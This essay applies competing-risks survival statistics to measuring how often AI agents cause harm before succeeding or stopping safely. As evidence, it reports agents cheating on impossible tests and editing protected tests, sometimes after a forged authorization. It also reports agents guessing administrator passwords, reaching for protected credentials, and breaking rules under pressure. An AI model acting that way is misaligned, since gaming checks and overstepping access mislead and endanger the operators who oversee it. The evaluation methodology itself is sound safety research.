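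Bouke points out that the benchmark did not record flagging as a separate outcome. Counting the flags would help show how much cheating flagging could have prevented. If GPT-5 had flagged only five tasks in 100, flagging could not have prevented 45 cases of cheating. A high count would be less conclusive, because some flags would come from the 46 tasks in 100 on which the model hadn't cheated anyway. To estimate the hazard of cheating among runs still in progress, an analyst would also need to know when each flag and each act of cheating occurred.

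Some evidence suggests that the flags were not random. Zhong and colleagues report that the option to flag reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks relatively little. Random flags would have reduced success on those tasks about as much as they reduced cheating on the impossible ones.

The benchmark also shows that the constant-hazard formula can overestimate the harm rate by a wide margin. Averaged over all the models, the cheating rate was 33% when models had one submission and 38% when they were allowed several. If the hazard were 33% at every submission, the total would reach 98% after ten. Models that don't cheat on their first submission evidently seldom do so later, at least on the same task.

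### Comparing the risk per step

Someone choosing between an old and a new AI system can use *cause-specific regression* to compare how dangerous they are at each step. The regression models the hazard of harm among episodes that are still running. In its usual form, the Cox model, the new system's hazard at every step equals the old system's hazard multiplied by a constant, exp(β), called the *cause-specific hazard ratio*. The regression estimates β. A ratio of 2 means that a running episode is twice as likely to end in harm at any given step with the new system.

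For step-by-step records, the analyst can compare systems' harm rates with ordinary logistic regression. Each step of each running episode becomes one row, marked 1 if the step ended in harm and 0 if it didn't. The predictors are the system, the step number and any relevant features of the task. The coefficient for the system gives an odds ratio, which is close to the hazard ratio when harm at any one step is rare. The analyst repeats the regression for successes and for safe stops.

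Compared with the baseline, the faster agent in the table would have a hazard ratio of 1 for harm and 3 for success. The less dangerous agent would have ratios of 0.5 for harm and 1 for success. The regressions therefore distinguish faster success from a lower hazard of harm, which the harm rate alone cannot do.

Episodes contribute no further rows after they succeed or stop. Standard Cox software gets the same result by coding them as censored. That coding caused the Kaplan-Meier error, but it causes no error here because the hazard concerns only episodes that are still running. For drug side effects, Allignol et al. (2016) call such an analysis valid but incomplete without a matching analysis of the competing events. Sørensen and colleagues write that the cause-specific model assumes independent competing risks, but as with the Aalen-Johansen estimator, that assumption is necessary only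 for questions about a world in which the competing events could not happen.

### Comparing the final share

A customer may care more about the share of tasks in which harm comes first than about the danger of each step. The *Fine-Gray model*, which Fine and Gray introduced in 1999, relates that share directly to the system and other predictors. It does this by modeling the *subdistribution hazard*, the chance of harm at a given step among all episodes that haven't yet ended in harm, including those that have already succeeded or stopped.

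Many people find the model puzzling because it keeps these finished episodes in the at-risk group, even though they can no longer end in harm. *On the relation between the cause-specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* (Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen, 2020) explains the model with a "reduction factor", the share of this enlarged group that is still running. Multiplying the cause-specific hazard by this factor gives the subdistribution hazard.

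In the four-step example from the previous section, 22.5% of episodes were still running before step 4, and 4.3% had already ended in harm. The enlarged group was therefore 95.7% of all episodes, and the reduction factor was 22.5 / 95.7, or 0.235. The cause-specific hazard at step 4 was 6%, so the subdistribution hazard was 1.41%. For the first three steps, the same calculation gives 1.00%, 1.52% and 1.85%. Putting all four into the Kaplan-Meier formula gives

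1 − (0.9900 × 0.9848 × 0.9815 × 0.9859) = 5.65%

This is the Aalen-Johansen estimate, so the subdistribution hazard is lower by exactly the amount needed to correct the Kaplan-Meier error.

The Fine-Gray model assumes that the new system's subdistribution hazard is a constant multiple θ of the old one's. If F₀ is the old system's probability of harm first by some step, the new system's is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)^θ

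When harm is rare, F is close to θ times F₀, so θ is roughly the ratio of the two harm rates. For example, if F₀ is 6.3% and θ is 0.5, F is 3.2%.

Comparing either the faster agent or the less dangerous agent with the baseline over ten steps would give a θ of about 0.5. The Fine-Gray model correctly shows that both agents do harm first about half as often as the baseline, but it doesn't show that they do so for different reasons.

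For the faster agent, the subdistribution hazard ratio also varies a lot from step to step, and the single fitted θ is a kind of average over those steps. At step 1 no episodes have ended, so the two agents have the same subdistribution hazard and the ratio is 1. By step 10 nearly all of the faster agent's episodes have finished, and the ratio is about 0.1. Putter and co-authors note that the cause-specific and subdistribution hazards typically can't both have constant ratios, so at least one of the two models is usually only an approximation.

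Misreading θ as a measure of danger can lead to odd conclusions. In a post for the statistics training company Statistical Horizons, Paul Allison simulates 10,000 subjects who can experience event A or event B. A variable, Z, affects only B. Cause-specific regression estimates Z's coefficient for event A at −0.009, close to the true value of zero. The Fine-Gray estimate is −0.214, which would wrongly be read as each unit of Z cutting the risk of A by about a fifth. The estimate is negative because Z raises the rate of B, and subjects who experience B can no longer experience A. Allison accepts the Fine-Gray model for predicting how many subjects will experience each event, but not for finding causes.

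### When the probabilities add up to more than one

If an analyst fits separate Fine-Gray models to harm, success and safe stops, the predicted probabilities can add up to more than 100%. Suppose the old system's probabilities are 90% for success and 5% for harm, and some combination of task features has a θ of 2 in both the success and harm models. The predictions become 1 − 0.10², or 99%, for success and 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, for harm, which add up to 108.75%.

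Austin, Steyerberg and Putter (2021), in *Fine-Gray subdistribution hazard models to simultaneously estimate the absolute risk*, found this problem in real data on 9,479 heart attack patients in Ontario. They used 33 predictors to estimate each patient's five-year risks of cardiovascular death and of death from other causes. For 4.9% of patients, the two risks added up to more than 100%. These patients were generally sicker and older, with an average age of 85 compared with 67 for the rest. Combining two cause-specific models avoided the problem.

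Only about 36% of those patients died within five years. Agent episodes seem more vulnerable to this problem because nearly all of them reach some outcome within a reasonable step budget. Austin and colleagues warn against relying on the model when the total incidence is high.

Bonneville, de Wreede and Putter (2024), in *Why you should avoid using multiple Fine-Gray models*, explain that a Fine-Gray model for one event limits the probability left for the others, but a separately fitted model for another event is not constrained by that limit. They recommend modeling all the cause-specific hazards and calculating the probabilities from them. They acknowledge that the two approaches have predicted about equally well in several medical datasets, and that a single Fine-Gray model may be defensible when the other events are of no interest.

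With step-by-step data, separate logistic regressions for harm, success and safe stops can produce hazards that add up to more than 100% at a step where episodes are very likely to end. A multinomial logistic regression prevents this because it models every possible outcome of a step together.

### Total and direct effects

Allison recommends cause-specific regression for questions about causes. But Young, Stensrud and colleagues argue in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) that a difference between two hazards is not necessarily a causal effect, even in a randomized trial, because the two groups still at risk may no longer be alike after the first step.

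An agent that finishes harmless tasks faster can have a higher overall hazard of harm without causing more harm. Suppose half the tasks are harmless and half are dangerous. With either of two systems, each dangerous task still running has a 2% chance of causing harm and a 10% chance of being completed at each step. The old system also completes 10% of its running harmless tasks per step, while the new one completes 50%. Both systems cause the same number of harms, but by step 5 the new one has finished most of its harmless tasks, so its overall hazard of harm is 1.8% per step, compared with 0.96% for the old system. A regression that ignored task type would make the new system look more dangerous.

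Adding the type of task to the regression solves the problem here. Evaluators can go further than most medical researchers by running both systems on the same tasks many times. This makes hazard ratios more trustworthy, but not completely, because two runs of the same task can also develop differently.

Young and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities calculated over everyone present at the start. They define the *total effect* of a treatment as the change it makes to the probability of an event when competing events occur as usual. The *direct effect* is the change it would make if there were no competing events. Compared with the baseline, the faster agent's total effect on harm within ten steps is a drop of 3.1 percentage points. If success couldn't end an episode and the hazard of harm stayed at 1% per step, both agents would do harm within ten steps in 9.6% of episodes, so the direct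 effect would be zero.

A treatment's total effect on an outcome can look protective only because the treatment causes a competing event. Young and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer drug that immediately kills every patient through heart disease. No patient who takes it will ever die of prostate cancer, so its total effect on prostate cancer deaths is protective. Conversely, *Considering Questions Before Methods in Dementia Research With Competing Events* points out that quitting smoking may raise a person's risk of dementia simply by keeping the person alive longer.

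The real trial that Young and colleagues analyze shows a milder version of this pattern. Of 125 patients on high-dose estrogen, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes. Of 127 on a placebo, 35 died of prostate cancer and 54 of other causes. Each group had 89 deaths. Reporting only prostate cancer deaths would make the treatment look helpful, while reporting only total deaths would hide the possible shift from one cause to another. Young and colleagues suggest reporting the total effects on both the event of interest and the competing event.

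How much this matters depends on whether the competing event is welcome. Young and colleagues give the example of a treatment that reduces hospital-acquired infections only by sending patients home sooner. A doctor or patient may not mind that. Likewise, an operator has little reason to object if an agent does less harm because it finishes its work sooner. But no operator would want an agent whose harm rate is zero because it refuses every task at step 1.

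The total effect is also much easier to estimate. If a lab assigns tasks to the two systems at random and no logs go missing, the difference between the two harm-first rates is an unbiased estimate of it. The direct effect requires untestable assumptions about what would have happened in the episodes that ended some other way, and a clear account of how to eliminate the competing event. Young and colleagues consider it unrealistic to keep every patient in the hospital, including those who have recovered. It is also unclear what it would mean for an agent to continue a task it has already finished.

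*A generalized theory of separable effects in competing event settings* describes another approach, for treatments that consist of separate parts. Researchers divide the treatment into a component that affects the event of interest and one that affects the competing event, then ask what each would do alone. Gorfine and Nevo think this works best when the components correspond to distinct mechanisms.

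The flag option in ImpossibleBench combines a new instruction with a new exit. A lab could separate their effects by adding a third condition in which the model receives the same instruction but the run continues after a flag. Comparing cheating before any flag in this condition with cheating in the original setup, up to the same submission, would suggest whether the wording changed the model's behavior. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because flags would still remove some runs from the comparison. Comparing total cheating in the third condition with total cheating when a flag ends the run would show the effect of letting the model leave. A model might react to having its flag ignored, but an operator without a working exit would face that reaction too.

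### Reporting hazards and incidences together

Latouche, Allignol and colleagues (2013) argue in *A competing risks analysis should report results on all cause-specific hazards* that researchers should report the hazards and cumulative incidences of every event side by side. One co-author is Jason Fine, who co-developed the Fine-Gray model. Bonneville and colleagues support studying all the events together, and cite 2012 papers led by Andersen and by Gerds that argue the same.

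Latouche and colleagues give an example comparing two ways of preparing leukemia patients for a stem cell transplant, a standard regimen and a gentler one. Patients can relapse, or they can die from the treatment first. Patients on the gentler regimen relapse at a higher rate (a cause-specific hazard ratio of 1.56) and die from the treatment at a lower rate (0.50). The Fine-Gray ratio for relapse is higher, at 1.83, because more of these patients survive the treatment and so remain at risk of relapse. A reader given only one of the relapse ratios would miss part of this.

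They also recommend using different names for the two kinds of hazard ratio, since many papers call both "HR", and checking whether each ratio is constant over time. Unlike Bonneville and colleagues, they recommend reporting Fine-Gray ratios for the competing event as well as the event of interest. The case for that seems weak for AI agents. Almost every episode ends, so separately fitted models are especially likely to conflict, and an Aalen-Johansen curve for each system already shows how the final shares differ.

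A comparison of two agents should therefore report each agent's hazards of harm, success and safe stopping at each step, the number of episodes at risk, and the cumulative incidence of all three outcomes up to the step budget. It should also state the budget and whether the agents knew it. Readers could then tell whether a lower harm rate came from safer steps, faster completion or more frequent stopping, and whether the agent had given up many successes to achieve it.

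## What the records cannot reveal about harm without success

An operator may want to give longer tasks to an agent that does harm first in 5.65% of short ones. Success would then come later, so episodes that used to end safely at step 2 would keep running. Some would end in harm, but the old records can't show how many.

The same problem arises in cancer statistics. *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* recounts that age-adjusted cancer mortality in the United States was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, while deaths from cardiovascular disease had fallen dramatically. Some of the people who no longer died of heart disease lived on to die of cancer. To judge whether cancer treatment had failed to improve, you would need to know how prone those people were to cancer. The older death records can't show that, because similar people died of heart disease first.

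### Latent event times

The usual approach assigns each episode a *latent event time* for harm, for success and for a safe stop. Each is the step at which that event would have happened if no other event had come first. The log records only the earliest of the three times and which event it belongs to. If an episode succeeds at step 3, its latent success time is 3, but its latent harm time could be step 4, any later step, or never.

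In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) calls probabilities about one latent time on its own "net" and probabilities about which event comes first "crude." The cumulative incidence of harm is a crude probability, and the records are enough to estimate it. The operator with longer tasks in mind wants something closer to a net probability.

### Two agents with the same log

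In this example, which ignores safe stops, two invented agents each run 100 episodes of at most two steps. The table shows how many episodes have each combination of latent times, which nobody could observe in practice. If both times fall in the same step, the episode counts as harm in the log.

| Agent | Latent harm time | Success at step 1 | Success at step 2 | Success later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
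| A | Step 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| A | Step 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| A | Later | 35 | 21 | 14 | 70 |
| B | Step 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| B | Step 2 | 40 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| B | Later | 5 | 21 | 14 | 40 |

Both agents produce the same log: 10 harms and 45 successes at step 1, 10 harms and 21 successes at step 2, and 14 episodes still running. But if success could not end an episode, agent A would do harm in 30 episodes by step 2 and agent B in 60. The agents differ only in how many of the 45 episodes that succeeded at step 1 would have led to harm at step 2, which is 10 for agent A and 40 for agent B.

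Agent A's latent times are independent, since harm times split in the ratio 10 : 20 : 70 whatever the success time, but agent B's are dependent. In general, for every dependent set of latent times there is an independent set, like agent A's, that generates the same records. The statistician David Cox first raised this point in 1959, and Tsiatis proved it for any number of events.

The proof constructs the twin by giving each outcome its own independent latent time, with the cause-specific hazard taken from the log. In agent B's log, the hazard of harm is 10/100 at step 1 and 10/45 at step 2, so the twin does harm by step 2 with probability 1 − (0.9 × 35/45), or 30%. This is the Kaplan-Meier calculation, which always gives the right answer for the independent twin, whether or not the twin is the agent that produced the log.

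A good fit to the data is not evidence that the risks are independent, because a model that assumes independence can always match the observed curves. Tsiatis remarked that studies assuming independence often ended by expressing satisfaction with how well their fitted curves matched the observed ones. In one of the paper's invented cases, 37% of animals would live to age 10 (in arbitrary units) if a certain cause of death were the only one. Assuming independence gives 14%, even with perfect data and no errors in the calculation.

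The records also cannot show how the latent times are related. Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom (2012) report in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* that Martin Crowder showed in 1991 that even someone who knew the full distribution of each latent time separately could not work out their joint distribution from such records. Crowder called this an "identifiability crisis".

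### How far apart the possible answers are

The records still rule some answers out. In 1976 Arthur Peterson gave limits that need no assumption about dependence. Write T_harm for the latent harm time and T_first for the time of whichever event comes first. Then

P(harm first by step t) ≤ P(T_harm ≤ t) ≤ P(T_first ≤ t)

- If harm came first by step t, the latent harm time is at most t, which gives the left-hand inequality.
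- If the latent harm time is at most t, then something has ended the episode by step t, because the first event can't come later than harm. This gives the right-hand one.

In the 1,000-episode example, harm came first by step 4 in 5.65% of episodes, and 86.5% had ended in some way by then. With success and safe stops removed, the probability of harm by step 4 could therefore be anywhere from 5.65% to 86.5%. It would be 5.65% if every episode that succeeded or stopped safely by step 4 would otherwise have stayed harmless through that step, and 86.5% if all of them would have done harm by then. Assuming that the time to harm is independent of the times to success and safe stopping gives 12.4%, but the log contains no evidence favoring that value over others in the range.

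Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025) note in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* that Peterson's limits are the tightest obtainable from the observed data alone, but usually wide. The upper limit can be lowered slightly when records are kept in steps. The formula allows an episode that succeeds during step 4 to do harm before that step ends. If a step is a single tool call, this can't happen, and the upper limit drops to 78.85%.

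Recording more episodes of the same kind would reduce the sampling error at both ends of the range but would not close the gap between them. The gap is the share of episodes that ended in success or a safe stop, so we can learn less about harm without success from the logs of a more capable agent. The ten-step range is 6.3% to 68.8% for the baseline agent in the previous section and 3.1% to 97.6% for the faster agent, which finishes nearly everything.

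The operator planning longer tasks probably wants to remove success and keep safe stops. That narrows the range to 5.65–66.15%, and assuming independence gives 10.4%.

Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, credit Crowder with recognizing that Peterson's limits are sharp at each time, but that some curves lying between them are still impossible. For example, suppose that by step 2 the true curve is ten points above the lower limit, because a tenth of all episodes ended some other way and would have done harm by then. Those episodes still count at step 4 and later, so the gap between the curve and the lower limit can never shrink.

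### Why independence is doubtful for agents

Evidence on agents with blocked tasks suggests that how soon an agent can finish a task helps predict how soon it would do harm there, which would mean the two times are not independent.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on barriers that no legitimate repair could get past. Some of the agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or substituted another file for the locked one under test. In all the paired runs with a persistent barrier, every detected unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence that it was blocked. Agents in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) likewise began to treat a hard rule as negotiable only after repeated failures. When the researchers removed the cues of urgency, the same dead end led to a refusal.

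Completing a task and causing harm can be the same act. Many tasks in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) can be completed in full only by touching something the agent must leave alone, such as an unapproved payment or records under a hold. The agent can either meet part of the goal and report back, or break the rule and finish. Such tasks have no latent time to an honest success.

If hard tasks both delay success and make shortcuts more likely, 12.4% is too high, because the episodes that finished early were probably on safer tasks. But being blocked may also change what the agent does. If an agent prevented from completing an easy task starts taking shortcuts, the episodes that finished early would become more dangerous than the log suggests, and the true figure could be well above 12.4%.

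The strength of the effect also seems to vary considerably between models. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven software repairs with tests that no correct fix could pass. In 46 runs without added social pressure, no model edited the protected tests. The only three edits in the single-agent experiments followed a forged message claiming that a human had authorized them. That is a much better record than the 2025 models had in ImpossibleBench, but the sample is tiny, and the prompt told the models at the outset that the tests were contradictory, so they did not have to find out by failing. Misconduct can also occur when a task isn't blocked. *Deviant Machines* (2026) mentions tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which faulty prompts left agents with no permitted solution, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

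### Assuming a strength of dependence

To get a single answer, an analyst can assume a *copula*, a formula that joins separate distributions into a joint one with a chosen strength of dependence. A common choice is the Clayton copula. With success and safe stops merged into one "other" event, it states that

P(T_harm > a, T_other > b) = [P(T_harm > a)^(−θ) + P(T_other > b)^(−θ) − 1]^(−1/θ)

where θ sets the strength. Once θ is fixed, the latent harm curve follows from the log by a method that Zheng and Klein published in 1995. Whenever a harm occurs, the share of episodes still running drops while the curve for the other event stands still, so the resulting change in (share running)^(−θ) belongs entirely to harm. Adding up those changes gives the harm curve.

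With θ = 2, for example, harm at step 4 reduces the share still running from 22.5% to 21.15%, so the share raised to the power −2 increases by 2.602. The earlier steps contribute 0.020, 0.073 and 0.420, bringing the total to 3.116. P(T_harm > 4) is therefore (1 + 3.116)^(−1/2), or 49.3%, and the probability of harm by step 4 is 50.7%.

The next table repeats this for other strengths of dependence, measured by Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. For two episodes picked at random, τ is the chance that the one with the earlier harm time also has the earlier time for the other event, minus the chance that it has the later one.

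| Kendall's τ | θ | Harm by step 4 with other events removed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.67 | 7.2% |
| −0.2 | −0.33 | 9.4% |
| 0 | 0 (independence) | 12.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.7% |

All five rows fit the log perfectly. The result also depends on the formula. At a τ of 0.5, the Gumbel copula, another popular formula, gives 40.4% instead of 50.7%.

Schwarz and colleagues consider assuming a known copula about as unrealistic as assuming independence. *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring* (2026) adds that such assumptions generally can't be tested directly, because they concern the latent times. It also points out that ties can carry information in models where a common shock causes both events, which is a reason to keep a separate code for steps that both finish the task and do harm.

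Analysts can use copulas more modestly, to report how the answer changes over a plausible range of τ. *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference* (2026) cites a 2008 study by Huang and Zhang that did this for regression models. In the example, an analyst confident that τ lies between −0.2 and 0.2 could report 9.4% to 19.4% under the Clayton formula. That range is far more useful than 5.65% to 86.5%, but all of the extra precision comes from the analyst's belief about τ.

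### A factor that shifts only one event

Information about the tasks can sometimes replace that confidence. Heckman and Honoré showed in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) that measured differences between subjects can overcome the Cox-Tsiatis result if the latent times follow certain standard regression models. Another approach uses an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some factor affects only one of the two latent times.

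Suppose a lab assigns tasks at random to be short or long, and separately puts live credentials within the agent's reach or out of it. It assumes that length affects only the success time and that credentials affect only the harm time. Invented shares of episodes still running at step 10 might be:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials out of reach | 19.9% | 48.6% |
| Credentials within reach | 19.3% | 41.6% |

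If the latent times were independent, the share still running would be the product of one factor that depends on task length and another that depends on whether credentials are within reach. Putting credentials within reach would then reduce that share by the same proportion for short and long tasks. It reduces the share by 3% for short tasks and 14% for long ones, so if the exclusions hold, the times are not independent. Under a Clayton copula, the two diagonals of the table must have the same total once each share is raised to the power −θ, and this happens only when θ = 2.

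Hiabu, Lo and Wilke (2023) proved the first result of this kind for competing risks in *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions*. Their method needs factors that vary continuously and very large samples. They simulated 100,000 subjects at a time and found that fewer gave noisy or biased estimates. In *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, Akhmedov (2026) extends the method to categories like those in the table and asks whether data could show the assumptions to be false.

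The records can test some assumptions about how harm and success are related, though statisticians have often thought otherwise. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (Shih, Lo and Wilke, 2026) states that any restriction which yields more informative results is untestable. That is true of independence, because a model in which harm and success are independent can reproduce any possible log. But Akhmedov shows that two exclusion restrictions combined with an Archimedean copula (a family that includes Clayton and Gumbel) do not fit every possible log. In the example above, a single value of θ has to balance the table at steps 5, 10 and 20, and the split between harm and success has to be consistent across the four cells. If no value of θ meets these conditions, the data refute the model.

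A failed test shows only that at least one assumption is wrong. The fault could lie with either exclusion, the copula family or the assumption that dependence stays constant. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumptions true. With agents, both exclusions would be easy to challenge, because credentials within reach could help an agent finish sooner and a longer task gives it more files to damage. Random assignment fixes neither problem.

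The test also works only when the factors are neither too weak nor too strong. In Akhmedov's simulations with the weakest factors, a τ of 0.2 and 2,000 subjects, the confidence set based on running shares alone covered an average of 77% of the allowed range of τ. With 8,000 subjects, adding the type of the first event raised the proportion of usable runs with informative sets from about a third to nearly all. But with the strongest factors and 2,000 subjects, some cells had almost no events of one type, and the type of the first event was unusable in every run. The model also allows only two competing events, so an analyst would have to merge safe stops with success.

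Methods that make weaker assumptions reveal less about harm. Shih and colleagues assume no particular copula and require only two continuous factors that affect harm but do not affect the other event, which lets them recover the ratio of the two effects. A lab could learn that one factor matters twice as much as another for the timing of harm, without learning how much either matters. Willems and colleagues assume nothing about dependence, but they choose a regression model for the latent time and keep only the coefficients that satisfy Peterson's limits for every kind of subject at once. This gives an interval for each factor's effect.

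### Whether latent times mean anything

Some statisticians would reject the whole exercise. *Understanding competing risks* lists three criticisms of latent times: how they depend on each other can't be determined from the records, they are somewhat hypothetical because nobody can observe them, and their usefulness for the questions researchers actually have is disputed. It recommends working with cause-specific hazards, since adding latent times gains nothing.

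The criticism is especially strong for an agent that has finished its task, because the agent could then sit idle, check its work again or start on another list of records, and each of these would give a different harm time. Prentice and colleagues raised this objection in 1978 about removing a cause of failure.

In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues ruled out success on the same software tasks in two ways. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time when the tests were contradictory and 76% of the time when they changed a single expected result. GPT-5 has no single rate of cheating "without success" on these tasks, because the rate depends on how success was ruled out.

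People who design and deploy agents can't avoid hypothetical questions. When they decide whether to assign longer tasks or remove an option to stop, they must consider conditions that the current records don't describe. Gorfine and Nevo ask analysts to state which hypothetical they mean, such as the direct effect or the effect among only those subjects who would avoid the competing event under either treatment.

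There is no definite answer to when a finished episode would have done harm if it had continued. However, a lab can double the length of an agent's tasks and measure how often the agent then does harm within 20 steps.

### Removing an exit for real

Experiments are the best available way to narrow the range of possible estimates. Medical researchers can rarely eliminate a cause of death to see what happens, but a lab needs only an afternoon to change the ways an agent's run can end.

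*Knowing When to Stop* tested agents against the same kinds of barrier with and without a tool for handing off the task. With the tool, only 29 runs contained an unsafe request, 24 of them by Gemini 3.5 Flash and five by Claude Haiku 4.5. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) used a harness (the software around a model) that pushed agents to persist on three tasks that a documented rule made impossible. The harness raised the violation rate in every model tested.

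These experiments used blocked tasks, but most tasks in ordinary use are feasible. *Deviant Machines* therefore calls for matched comparisons of blocked and feasible tasks under identical safeguards. A third version, in which success is possible but takes more steps, would be more relevant to an operator considering longer tasks.

A lab can also follow up the episodes whose latent harm times are missing. In the worked example, 200 episodes succeeded at step 1, and they account for 20 points of the gap between 5.65% and 86.5%. Suppose the lab gives each of those agents more work of the same kind as soon as the agent finishes, and six of them do harm by step 4. Those episodes then contribute 0.6 points, where before they could have contributed anything from 0 to 20, and the range narrows to 6.25% to 67.1%. Following up successes at steps 2 and 3 in the same way would narrow it further.

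The extra work has to resemble what the operator plans to assign, and the agent must not be able to anticipate it, or its behavior on the first task may change too. Starting from saved copies of the environment makes the comparison cleaner, as when Zhang started every condition from the same snapshot of a repository. A lab could save each episode just before it finishes, then repeatedly run one copy to completion and give another a longer task. Safe stops are harder to extend, because an agent that asks for help and is told to carry on learns something about its operator.

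## How risk changes as an episode goes on

Suppose a lab has measured an agent's hazard of harm on 20-step tasks and now wants to give it 40-step tasks. The lab could assume that the later steps will be about as dangerous as the earlier ones, or hope that an agent that has caused no harm for 20 steps is unlikely to start. Researchers have debated a similar question about ordinary errors since 2025, and the difficulties they ran into also apply to harm.

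### The half-life debate

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, rates each of its tasks by how long a human expert needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates that it succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that a very simple statistical model fits these data about as well as METR's own curve. In that model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need, so its success rate decays exponentially with task length and its 50% time horizon is a half-life.

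Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. One possible explanation is that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task because agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

The constant-hazard model also predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon will be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 32%, of its 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model in the data, which is a ratio of about 25%. Ord thought the difference was within the margin of error. Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies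 a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. It gives the probability of success at a task of length t as

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^k]

where s sets the scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every model's k came out below 1. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted in February that his constant-hazard model was probably wrong. He put the typical k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

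The difference matters most when an operator needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard implies a 99% success rate on tasks that take a human 52 seconds, while a k of 0.6 implies that rate only on tasks that take three seconds. Ord adds that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. It is therefore unclear how short a task must be for an agent to be that reliable.

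METR's data record whether an agent completed each task, but not when it failed during a run, so the falling hazard curve comes from comparing short tasks with other, longer tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a curve can't distinguish a hazard that falls within each task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The curve is therefore not enough to show that an agent becomes safer the further it gets into a long episode.

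### How a mixture imitates a falling hazard

*Frailty* is the statistical term for unmeasured differences between subjects (here, tasks) that raise or lower the hazard throughout an episode. For example, one database might have a more confusing permission system than another.

Suppose half of a lab's tasks are risky, with a 10% hazard of harm at every step, and half are mild, with a 1% hazard. To keep the arithmetic simple, harm is the only way an episode can end. The lab runs 1,000 episodes of each type without knowing which is which.

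| Step | Risky episodes still running | Mild episodes still running | Pooled hazard of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 656 | 961 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 387 | 914 | 3.7% |
| 20 | 135 | 826 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 16 | 676 | 1.2% |

At step 1, 100 risky episodes and 10 mild ones end in harm, so the pooled hazard is 110 out of 2,000, or 5.5%. By the start of step 20, most of the risky episodes have ended in harm, leaving 135 risky episodes and 826 mild ones. About 22 of these 961 end in harm at that step. The pooled hazard is therefore 2.3%, less than half its value at step 1, although neither type of task has become safer.

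The 2.3% is correct for an episode picked at random from those still running at step 20. It is far too low for a risky episode, which still has a 10% chance of ending in harm at the next step. If an operator concluded from the falling curve that this agent becomes safer as an episode goes on, and gave it a new batch of risky tasks, 88% would end in harm within 20 steps.

METR's own curve is the log-logistic,

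S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls with length. Zhao proves that if β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly this curve. The result for Weibull curves is similar. If frailty multiplies a task's hazard by a fixed amount, a fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with any true within-task shape of 0.6 or more, including shapes above 1, for which the hazard rises. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and very uneven difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, even lower than the 0.6 that had helped to change Ord's mind.

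Ord warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, the average over all tasks will seem to have a declining hazard even if the hazard is constant within each task.

The half-life debate involves only one event, failure. When success can end an episode too, a mixture can also make the pooled hazard of harm rise. This happened with the agent described earlier, which finished its harmless tasks quickly and was left mostly with dangerous ones. The rise from 1% to 6% in the four-step worked example could have the same cause.

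Mixing could also explain why allowing several submissions in ImpossibleBench raised the cheating rate so little. If some models cheat on some tasks almost every time, most of that cheating happens on the first submission, and the runs that continue are mostly ones where cheating was unlikely from the start.

Frailty also distorts comparisons between agents. Suppose a new agent halves the hazard on both types of task, to 5% and 0.5%. At step 20 its pooled hazard is 1.8%, which is 80% of the old agent's, not 50%. The comparison understates the improvement because more of the new agent's risky episodes have lasted to step 20. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) describes an imaginary drug trial with the same pattern. The drug halves every patient's hazard, but its apparent effect weakens midway through the trial and later returns.

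Bartlett and colleagues point out that these distortions are smaller when the event is rare. This is less reassuring for agents than for patients because success is common, even if harm is rare. If the safer tasks also tend to be quicker, success will change the mix of running episodes just as harm does here.

### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once can help distinguish a mixture from a hazard that really falls. In the example above, the agent gets through 20 steps without harm in 12.2% of risky episodes and 81.8% of mild ones, or 47.0% overall. If the lab runs every task twice, the probability that both runs avoid harm is

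(0.122² + 0.818²) / 2 = 34.2%

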